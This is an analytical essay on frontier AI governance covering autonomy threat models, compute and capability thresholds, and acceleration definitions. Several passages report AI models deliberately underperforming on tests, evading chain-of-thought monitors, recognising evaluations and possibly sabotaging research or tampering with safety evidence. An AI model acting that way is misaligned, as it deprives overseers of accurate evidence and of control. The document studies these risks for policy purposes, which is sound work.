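Companies have used "autonomy" to refer to at least three dangers. A model might survive and copy itself without help, acquiring money and computing power and resisting shutdown. A misaligned model might sabotage the work of the people who rely on it. Or a model might be able to do AI research. A model can pose one of these dangers without posing the others. For example, a model that could never survive on its own might still plant a flaw in the code of a company that uses it, and a model that is very capable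 at research might have no tendency to sabotage anything.

OpenAI used to group several of these under one category, Model Autonomy. In April 2025 it split that category into AI self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation. Only self-improvement became a tracked category, for which OpenAI sets thresholds and measures each major release. The other two became research categories, for which OpenAI is still working out how the harm would happen and how to test for it. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and undermining safeguards are also research categories.

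OpenAI explained that self-improvement needed different tests and posed a distinct risk: AI capabilities could accelerate rapidly, which would be hard to track and could have severe, hard-to-predict consequences.

Anthropic moved in a similar direction. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a practice report on misalignment for the company in October 2025, when its policy had come into force mainly for human misuse. They judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of misaligned models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. The first "autonomy threat model" in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was sabotage, which the company had renamed "misalignment in high-stakes settings" by August. The second is the acceleration of AI research, according to the summary *Autonomy Threat Models*, and neither is about a model surviving and copying itself.

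Defenders of the downstream approach say that assessing domains such as autonomy makes a research-automation category unnecessary, but much of what both companies still classify as autonomy is the ability to do AI research. If OpenAI removed self-improvement from its framework, its only tracked categories would be biological and chemical weapons and cyberattack. Long-range autonomy would still require a report on safeguards against misalignment, but only for models that had reached High or Critical in a tracked category.

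The cyber category would fill part of the gap. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before it uses a High-cyber model widely inside the company, because a model that can break into other systems might also escape OpenAI's control. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, likewise urge policymakers to consider what such a model would do by itself when it has a difficult goal and weakly enforced limits, as well as what a criminal could do with Mythos Preview.

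A model could still be excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking. One of OpenAI's self-improvement tests consists of 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78 percent, below the level OpenAI associates with High self-improvement, even though it had reached Critical in cyber. Another model might reach High in self-improvement before Critical in cyber, and the cyber threshold would then give no warning.

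A defender of the existing risk categories could keep testing research ability without giving it a category of its own. Developers test knowledge of virology without having a virology category, because the results help them assess the risk of biological weapons. Research ability could similarly serve as evidence about loss of control. This position is coherent, but the developer would still have to decide what level of research ability called for stronger safeguards, and that level would in effect be a research-automation threshold.

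### Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems

Anthropic's policy offers a more promising way to cover research automation through an existing domain. Its threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and deception. A system crosses the threshold if it could plausibly carry out irreversible sabotage, whether deliberate or inadvertent, that would make a later global catastrophe much more likely.

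Anthropic expects this to apply first to models widely used inside major AI companies. Such models could manipulate how their successors are trained and deployed, and tamper with evidence about the successors' safety. The policy therefore covers one of the main dangers of automated research without referring to the speed of progress.

The threshold depends on how a company uses a model as well as on what the model can do. A company could push a model over the threshold without further training by giving the model access to more code or by relying on its work with less review. Biological and cyber thresholds don't depend on use in this way.

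Anthropic recommends that a developer whose systems exceed the threshold make a strong argument that those systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first the argument might rest mainly on what the models cannot do. Later it would probably need access restrictions, code review, monitoring, and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive. This recommendation is for the whole industry. Anthropic itself commits to describing its models and monitoring in its risk reports, and it expects to meet the recommended standard but does not guarantee it.

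Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that their known misalignment would do little harm, and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It adds that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the damage from most kinds of misalignment. Anthropic still raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cyber evaluations had made it less certain.

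If every developer adopted a threshold like this and applied it well, the second premise would be much stronger. But to apply it, an assessor has to know which research tasks the models do, what they can change, and who checks their work. The downstream approach would then end up regulating the research process under the heading of misalignment.

### Whether the tests would catch a system built by automated research

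Defenders of the downstream approach can again reply that developers can test the finished model, however they made it. Testing works well for abilities that a model can demonstrate directly, such as taking over a simulated network. A far more capable successor would probably also do better on cyber tests, since scores have risen steeply from one generation to the next.

The reply is weaker for abilities that no domain covers. OpenAI tracks a category only if it can identify a plausible route to severe harm and measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These conditions are sensible because nobody can test for everything, but they exclude dangers nobody has thought of yet. Anthropic's policy mentions energy, robotics and weapons development as fields where rapid automated research could threaten international security. A model that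 could design a powerful new conventional weapon might still score unremarkably on biology and cyber assessments.

OpenAI gives a similar reason for one of its new biological tests, in which a model invents its own methods. It suggests that scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are "hard to anticipate".

Developers can add domains as they learn of new dangers, and OpenAI's research categories exist partly for that purpose. But developers must first work out how the harm would occur and then build a test for it, and faster research leaves them less time to do this before a dangerous model arrives. Existing tests can also stop being useful. OpenAI replaced older self-improvement tests because models were reaching the top of the scale on one and some questions in another had no solution under test conditions. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026),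 a commentary on the company's report of that name, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have also saturated, which left the company less confident in its "low" rating.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This is harmless in itself, but it becomes a problem if the model then behaves differently from how it would in real use. The model might hide an ability or follow rules it would otherwise break.

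OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra contains some of the clearest evidence that a model could hide an ability. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model deliberately underperformed on tests without being caught. The monitors examine a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. Astra controlled this text better than its predecessor did and was less likely to write anything incriminating in it. These results come largely from experiments in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't establish that Astra wants to. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety rules.

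Mowshowitz, who writes regular commentaries on system cards, reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the next version showed more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz expects future Astra models to be aware of every test unless OpenAI changes course, though no published result has shown awareness that complete. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

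Deliberate underperformance makes low scores less reliable than high ones. A model cannot fake a completed attack on a network, so a success is convincing even if the model detected that it was being tested. A failure could mean that the model lacked the ability, had bad luck, had too small a budget or failed deliberately. Even without deception, ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31 percent. Reassuring findings, such as that a model cannot replace a leading biologist, are therefore the least reliable. Anterola and colleagues suggest that evaluation awareness might explain why Claude Opus 4.6 appeared less helpful than Opus 4.5 in the biological trial.

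Under OpenAI's framework, testers can respond to sandbagging by finding a way to draw out the model's full ability or by assuming a cautious upper limit on it. The second approach protects people even when the first fails, but a developer that used it for every domain would soon have to treat most advanced models as dangerous.

Alignment tests are harder to protect because they measure what a model chooses to do. A misaligned model that recognises a test can behave well until it ends, and raising the upper estimate of its ability does not correct for this. OpenAI added a warning to the GPT-6 Astra card that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. It also clarified which alignment tests it had built after training. Assessors need to know how a model was trained because good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model has already practised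 on similar cases.

Anthropic's case that it has not missed severe misalignment depends even more on this kind of knowledge. Besides test results, the company cites its experience with earlier models and the particular training processes it used. If AI agents redesigned training in ways that no person fully understood, both would be weaker evidence, even if test scores stayed the same.

Anthropic's policy also considers the possibility that AI systems will produce much of the evidence in a risk assessment and might manipulate it. In that case, it recommends that developers apply very high standards of evidence and consider whether key findings are suspect. This recommendation appears under the threshold for automated R&D, which the downstream approach would remove. A developer that removed the threshold would need to add the same requirement to its misalignment assessment.

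## Compute thresholds when research makes training more efficient

Even good biological and cyber assessments protect people only if developers run them on the right models. The third premise of the downstream approach is that compute thresholds or general capability thresholds identify those models. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have all used compute thresholds.

### Estimating training compute

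A language model contains billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each token of training text, the developer's computers perform about six operations per parameter. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into predicting the next token, and roughly four go into working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. The total is therefore

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens.

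The largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, *N* includes only the parameters in use.

A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware. If 25,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they perform 10^19 a second and reach 10^26 after about 116 days. The developer knows the size of its cluster and the planned length of the run before it starts, so it can estimate in advance whether the run will cross a legal compute threshold.

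The compute used for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, is harder for outsiders to estimate. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, but only the developer knows how many attempts the model generated, including the many that may have contributed little to the final result.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has the lowest of the three thresholds. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore to pose systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model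 secure. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold.

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that the Act's code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. A compute threshold can therefore lead to an assessment of research automation, although Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act applies to models used only inside a company.

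California's compute threshold is ten times higher. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text as archived by AGORA, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, must publish basic information when releasing it and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and sets thresholds for them. The company must summarise the test results when it releases a new frontier model.

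Developers that cross California's compute threshold only have to disclose whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to the California Assembly's (2025) analysis of the bill. They do not have to run any particular test. The threshold makes a company's own assessments binding, but their quality still depends on the company. For developers below the threshold, even reporting incidents is voluntary.

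New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and relies on published frameworks and incident reports, which are due within 72 hours. Illinois has enacted a broadly similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

Under SB 53, a developer has to add the compute from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" to that of the original run, so a company can't stay below the threshold by dividing training into stages. The EU also counts later training, and the recitals to the AI Act, which guide its interpretation, include the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

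California's text does not mention synthetic data, so it may leave a gap for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. A company might train one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and use its answers to train another from scratch with 5 × 10^25. The second model could gain much of the first one's ability while staying below California's threshold. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a version of New York's law that also covered smaller models if they cost at least $5 million to build, which would close part of this gap.

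Training thresholds do not count the compute used to run the finished model, although a larger token budget improved models' performance in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack.

### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

The main problem for premise 3 is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, a method that also underlies the ECI. They then assumed that

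*capability* = *k* × ln(*compute*) + *b*,

where *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* measures the quality of the training methods.

Leading models have gained from both, so the two are hard to separate. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* within three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each generation shared a training recipe and differed mainly in compute. Their estimates averaged 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

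At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and less than 10^25 in about 15 months. The 25,000 chips in the earlier example would then take less than 12 days instead of 116. If automation doubled the pace of this research, each year would bring two years of gains, so the requirement would fall 36-fold a year and pass below 10^25 in under eight months.

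| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Operations needed after one year | Time until below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 15 months |
| 9-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 13 months |
| 36-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 8 months |
| 50-fold | 2.0 × 10^24 | 7 months |

The true rate is very uncertain. Estimates from the three Llama generations range from no improvement to a 50-fold fall each year, mostly because they imply different values of *k*. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best training methods instead of those with the highest capability, their central estimate was ninefold. Even the 36-fold rate is within the range for past progress, so estimates of this kind could easily fail to show a doubling.

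Automation might also speed up efficiency research by less than it speeds up other work, because researchers need compute to find out whether a new training method works. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic does not settle whether efficiency research speeds up less, because METR did not measure the compute needed to reach a given level of capability.

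The calculation also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many methods help more in larger training runs. In a hypothetical example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. If real methods behave like this, savings should shrink as smaller runs become enough to reach a given capability. This probably matters little between 10^26 and 10^25 operations, but extending the same curve to 10^22 is risky.

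Despite these uncertainties, any acceleration in efficiency research makes a fixed compute threshold go out of date sooner. The threshold therefore becomes less reliable just as automation leaves less time to correct it.

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and its Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to complete a first review of the law's definitions. At the sixfold rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations when the law was enacted would take only about 10^25 by the review deadline.

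### Frontier models below the line

A compute threshold can still cover the most capable models as training becomes more efficient. Leading companies usually use efficiency gains to build better models, and if they also keep increasing compute, their newest models will stay above the threshold. The models that fall below it would come from smaller developers catching up with an earlier frontier. When California's legislators passed SB 53, they acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

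Frontier models can also fall below the threshold. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Many had used considerably fewer, and public estimates had typically been too high. According to Kaplan, better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to recent gains in capability.

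Kaplan's figure appears to include the later stages of training that SB 53 counts. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified this. If Anthropic counts compute the way the statute does, most of its 2026 releases fall outside the legal definition of a frontier model.

SB 53 still applies to Anthropic. A company counts as a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the compute threshold, and "most" implies that Anthropic has. But the duties to publish test results and report incidents apply only to frontier models, so Anthropic's system card for a Claude model below the threshold would be largely voluntary.

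The largest models may well remain above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than that. Nesov guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 had used less. If so, the threshold did not cover Opus 4.5 or its successor, Opus 4.6, even though Opus 4.5 came close to Anthropic's warning level in the biological trials. These are an outsider's guesses, and Nesov lowered earlier ones after the disclosure.

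Anthropic tested both models anyway, because its own policy does not depend on the legal definition. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to fulfil its obligations in California and the EU, and the document covers models that meet the legal definitions there. But OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds", so its cyber and biological assessments could continue even if every compute threshold failed.

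For these two companies, the downstream approach can still work when compute thresholds fail. It is less secure elsewhere. A company can narrow a voluntary policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its unfinished cyber category. The companies most likely to benefit from more efficient training are smaller and newer, and may have no comparable policy.

More efficient training would also make international agreements harder to enforce. The Plan A proposal would have developers publish their algorithmic advances, on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters may already be large enough, or may be soon. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute truly dangerous capabilities require, and guesses that matching Anthropic's Fable 5.0 with the newest methods would still take about 10^26 operations.

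### Revising the number

Supporters of compute thresholds can fairly answer that nobody meant them to be permanent. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on the study that preceded SB 53, defends thresholds as a way to keep rules proportionate. It also warns that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete and will need updating.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act directs the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary in response to developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". California's procedure is slower. Its Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes, and the legislature then has to pass a new law. Legislators removed a provision in an earlier version of the bill that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition.

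A regulator also has to decide whether a compute threshold should track a fixed level of danger or the frontier of AI development. Tracking a fixed level of danger would mean lowering the threshold about sixfold a year. SB 53 instead tasks the reviewers with ensuring that "frontier model" refers to models at the frontier of AI development. If leading companies keep using more compute, that could mean raising the threshold, which would leave models with dangerous but no longer exceptional abilities further outside the law's scope. Kaplan's figures suggest that California may now need to lower its threshold even to keep up with the frontier.

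Lowering a compute threshold brings in more models that don't need attention, because the same number of operations can produce very different models depending on when and how a developer uses them. The EU's threshold covers Llama 3.1, which newer models have long surpassed, because Meta trained it with 3.8 × 10^25 operations. California's threshold misses some of the most capable models of 2026. Lowering it to 10^25 operations would cover more of them but would also burden developers whose methods were old or inefficient.

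A regulator could correct for this by counting "effective" compute, which is adjusted for better training methods. But it would have to measure how capable the resulting models are to calculate the adjustment, so the compute threshold would in practice become a capability threshold.

The AI Act has a simpler solution, combining a compute threshold with designation by capability. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It can consider factors such as benchmark results, the quality of the training data and the number of users. But the provider of such a model has no duty to notify anyone, so somebody else has to notice it first, which is harder while only its developer can use it than once it is on sale.

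### Regulating the developer

Another response is to regulate based on the company instead of the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the main legal trigger should be a feature of the developer, such as how much it spends on AI research and development. Once a company qualifies, the rules can cover its conduct as a whole, including its research, security and internal use of AI.

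A trigger based on a developer's total spending suits automated research well because the danger may come from how a company uses many models together. Suppose a developer trains ten specialised models with 4 × 10^25 operations each and sets them to work on a successor. None of the ten crosses California's compute threshold, but the company is running a large automated research programme. A spending trigger would cover the company before the successor existed.

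SB 53 already applies its heaviest duties only to developers with high revenue. According to Reason Foundation, a Michigan bill would go further by having no compute threshold and covering any organisation that has spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Recommendations that California announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would subject all AI companies to baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training as well as before release.

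In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's early choices, including which companies the rules cover, to shape how the state manages AI risk for years. Ball served on the advisory group for their study of SB 53 and has since joined OpenAI.

Spending thresholds are vulnerable to the same efficiency gains, though less directly. If the price of a unit of compute stays the same, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $17 million after a year in which training became six times more efficient. A small company could then build a model as capable as today's while spending far less than Michigan's $100 million threshold. Automation might help it further by reducing the number of researchers it needs. A spending threshold works well for keeping the leading companies under supervision as their methods change, but it cannot guarantee that only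 regulated companies will have a particular capability.

Regulating the developer replaces the compute threshold as a way of deciding who has duties, but it doesn't settle which of the developer's models need a full biological or cyber assessment. A large developer may train hundreds of experimental models a year, and testing all of them would be wasteful, so someone still has to choose which ones to test.

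Compute could be a useful measure if regulators looked beyond individual training runs. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that companies report how they allocate their compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee that research. Automated researchers need chips to run, so a large shift of compute towards them would be visible in these reports even if no single training run was unusually big.

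### What compute thresholds still do well

SB 53 lists criteria for judging any new definition. A developer should be able to tell before training whether the law will apply to it, the decision should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it. A compute threshold does very well on the first criterion and reasonably well on the second. It does badly on the third, since public compute estimates for Claude models were typically too high and only Anthropic could correct them. A capability test does poorly on the first, because nobody can run it until there is a model to test.

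Another advantage of measuring compute is that a model cannot change how many operations its developer used to train it, whereas it may deliberately fail a capability test that it recognises. A large training run is therefore a good reason to look closely at a model even if its early test scores are low.

Regulators can therefore sensibly use compute to require an assessment but should not use it to excuse a model from one, particularly when the developer is already at the frontier or has used a stronger model to produce the training data. A run above 10^26 operations is expensive and rare enough to justify a full assessment, and the developer can prepare for it before training begins. Staying below that number no longer provides much reassurance, and at the sixfold rate it will provide less each year.

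## Thresholds on general capability and on the speed of progress

A regulator could measure capability directly instead of repeatedly revising a compute threshold, and require full biological and cyber assessments of every model above a certain general level. The third premise of the downstream approach would then hold despite the efficiency gains, because training with less compute would no longer take a dangerous model out of scope.

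### A general score as the first test

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the leading companies, uses thresholds on general capability. The developer first runs cheap public benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and the model has to score below a limit on each. METR suggests setting the limits somewhat below the best results of early 2024. For MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, it gives GPT-4o's score of 85.7 percent as a reference and leaves the developer to choose a lower limit.

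The model must also stay below limits on a few inexpensive tests of biology, cyber and AI research skills, and the developer must not have trained it specially on chemical or biological data. If any of these conditions is not met, the developer has to run the full assessments of dangerous capabilities. The condition on training data covers models with modest general ability but specialist knowledge of pathogens, the most obvious case that a threshold on general capability would miss.

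METR's template uses a general score as the downstream approach requires, but its full assessments still include automated AI R&D as one of three dangerous capabilities, alongside chemical and biological weapons and cyberattack.

A capability level that METR set with early 2024 in mind is also outdated, though this is less dangerous than an outdated compute threshold. Most new models from serious developers would now exceed it, so those developers would run more full assessments than they need to.

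### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Models soon reach the top of any single benchmark, so a lasting threshold needs a score that draws on many. The ECI combines them using item response theory, a method for comparing people who have taken different exams. Each model has an ability *θ*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *b* and a slope *a*, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. The predicted score is

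*score* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If *a* is 1, a model two units above that difficulty should score 88 percent, one four units above it 98 percent, and one six units above it 99.8 percent. The last two models differ in ability as much as the first two, but their scores are nearly the same. Software finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Two models' ratings can therefore be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on both sets.

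Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A 20-point gap elsewhere on the scale need not mean the same increase in usefulness or danger.

The index also misses whatever its benchmarks leave out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures of progress, including the ECI. All three draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and companies can therefore train models by rewarding correct ones. The fourth, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line, with no speed-up, fitted its results best, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data and could have missed a change. Even so, the index may well overstate progress on work that software cannot mark.

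Individual scores are also imprecise. In Epoch AI's data, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the threshold were 155, it would be unclear whether the model had crossed it. Scores are least certain for the most capable models, because few benchmarks are hard enough for them. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of how Anthropic uses the method, notes that most benchmarks are too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which makes its score less certain.

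A general score also averages abilities that matter separately. GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level in cyber but stayed below High in self-improvement, and one number cannot represent both results. This is tolerable if the developer uses the score only to decide which models need a full assessment and sets the threshold well below the level of concern. Using a low general score to dismiss a worrying cyber result would be a serious mistake.

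### Limits based on prediction

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals for limiting the capability of frontier models. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes a series of limits that AI companies would agree on, with new safeguards before each step up.

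Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure the steps. Companies would set common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI systems had reached a specific milestone.

Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from large amounts of text. If *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

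*loss* = −average of ln(*p*), and *perplexity* = e^*loss*.

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 25 percent has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. If that probability rises to 50 percent, perplexity falls to 2, and lower is better.

Perplexity avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold because it falls when a company finds better pretraining methods, as well as when it uses more chips. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone. Perplexity can also be measured before training ends. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be.

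But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, compared with o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed o3, the more capable model. A regulator that used loss to decide which models needed biological and cyber tests would make the same mistake.

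Companies could also raise their models' perplexity without making the models less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model assigns zero probability to some correct tokens, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one, such as an unusual choice of training data.

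Kaplan's third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that companies could spend the waiting time looking for better training methods.

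Larsen and colleagues worry that a company could accumulate those methods for a year, then use them all at once when the limit rose or when it decided to break the agreement. Others could steal them in the meantime. They also think that further training may already be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit. They still support the proposal, because a temporary delay has value and companies could strengthen a standard once it existed.

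These objections count against using perplexity alone. Pachocki acknowledged that it misses progress after pretraining and always intended to combine it with other measurements. Kaplan would also track overall capability after training, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A threshold triggered by either the loss or the final capability score would have covered both GPT-4.5 and o3.

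Such limits could help select models for assessment, but OpenAI and Anthropic mainly want them to control the pace of development. Under Pachocki's proposal, a company would have to wait for better oversight even if its next model seemed harmless in every biological and cyber test. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to go further. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that one of Amodei's five principles for such a law is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

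### How three companies define acceleration

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have thresholds that depend on the speed of progress. Anthropic's July 2026 policy has the most detailed one. The company reaches it if it sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improving at both twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation is substantially responsible, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further. Even without a measured speed-up, a company reaches the same threshold if its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost.

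Anthropic explains that doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If a company normally trains with three times as much compute each year and makes its methods three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the rate, the gain after a year would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because progress also depends on compute.

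Anterola and colleagues compare this wording with OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's threshold, from April 2025, is met when a model causes a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and the faster pace is sustainable for several months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold covers a model that people have used to accelerate AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It does not define "substantially".

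| | Speed | Duration | Compared with | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 times | One year | Expected and fastest past rates without significant AI help | Plausibly a substantial cause |
| OpenAI | 5 times | Several months | 2024 | The model causes it |
| Google DeepMind | "Substantially" faster | Unspecified | Historical rates | The model contributes |
| Anterola and colleagues' proposal | 5 times | At least three months | A fixed past period | No proof needed |

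Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures look very different, but they can represent the same amount of extra progress. If the normal rate is *r* a year, a company that works at *m* times that rate for *T* years gains an extra

(*m* − 1) × *r* × *T*.

A year at twice the normal rate produces extra progress of (2 − 1) × *r* × 1 = *r*. Three months at five times the normal rate produces (5 − 1) × *r* × ¼, which is also *r*. Either way, the company ends up a year ahead of where it would have been. The result also holds if capability grows exponentially and the extra progress is measured as a ratio instead of a difference.

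For the two thresholds to match exactly, "several months" has to mean three, and both companies have to use the same baseline. Even then, outsiders would have much less time to react under OpenAI's version, because a year's extra progress would arrive within three months.

### A common formula and the case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues proposed a version that all three companies could accept. If *C* is a model's capability score and *t* its release date, the rate of improvement between one of a company's frontier models and the next is

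*r*ₙ = (*C*ₙ − *C*ₙ₋₁) / (*t*ₙ − *t*ₙ₋₁).

The company crosses the threshold if this rate is at least five times its baseline rate *r*₀ and the two models are at least three months apart. If a company releases models more often than that, the calculation uses the most recent earlier model that is at least three months older.

Anterola and colleagues applied the formula to Claude Mythos Preview, which had a score of 161 when Anthropic published its system card on 7 April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only 61 days earlier, so they compared Mythos with Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 in November 2025. The gain was 16 points in 134 days, or about 43.6 points a year. For the baseline, they used the period from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when Anthropic's models gained 16 points in 357 days, or about 16.4 points a year. The ratio is 2.66, well below the threshold of 5. Mythos would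 have needed a score of about 175 to cross it. A comparison with Opus 4.6 would give a ratio of 3.29.

These figures are approximate because Anterola and colleagues had to read some scores from charts. Anthropic's version of the ECI uses a different selection of benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

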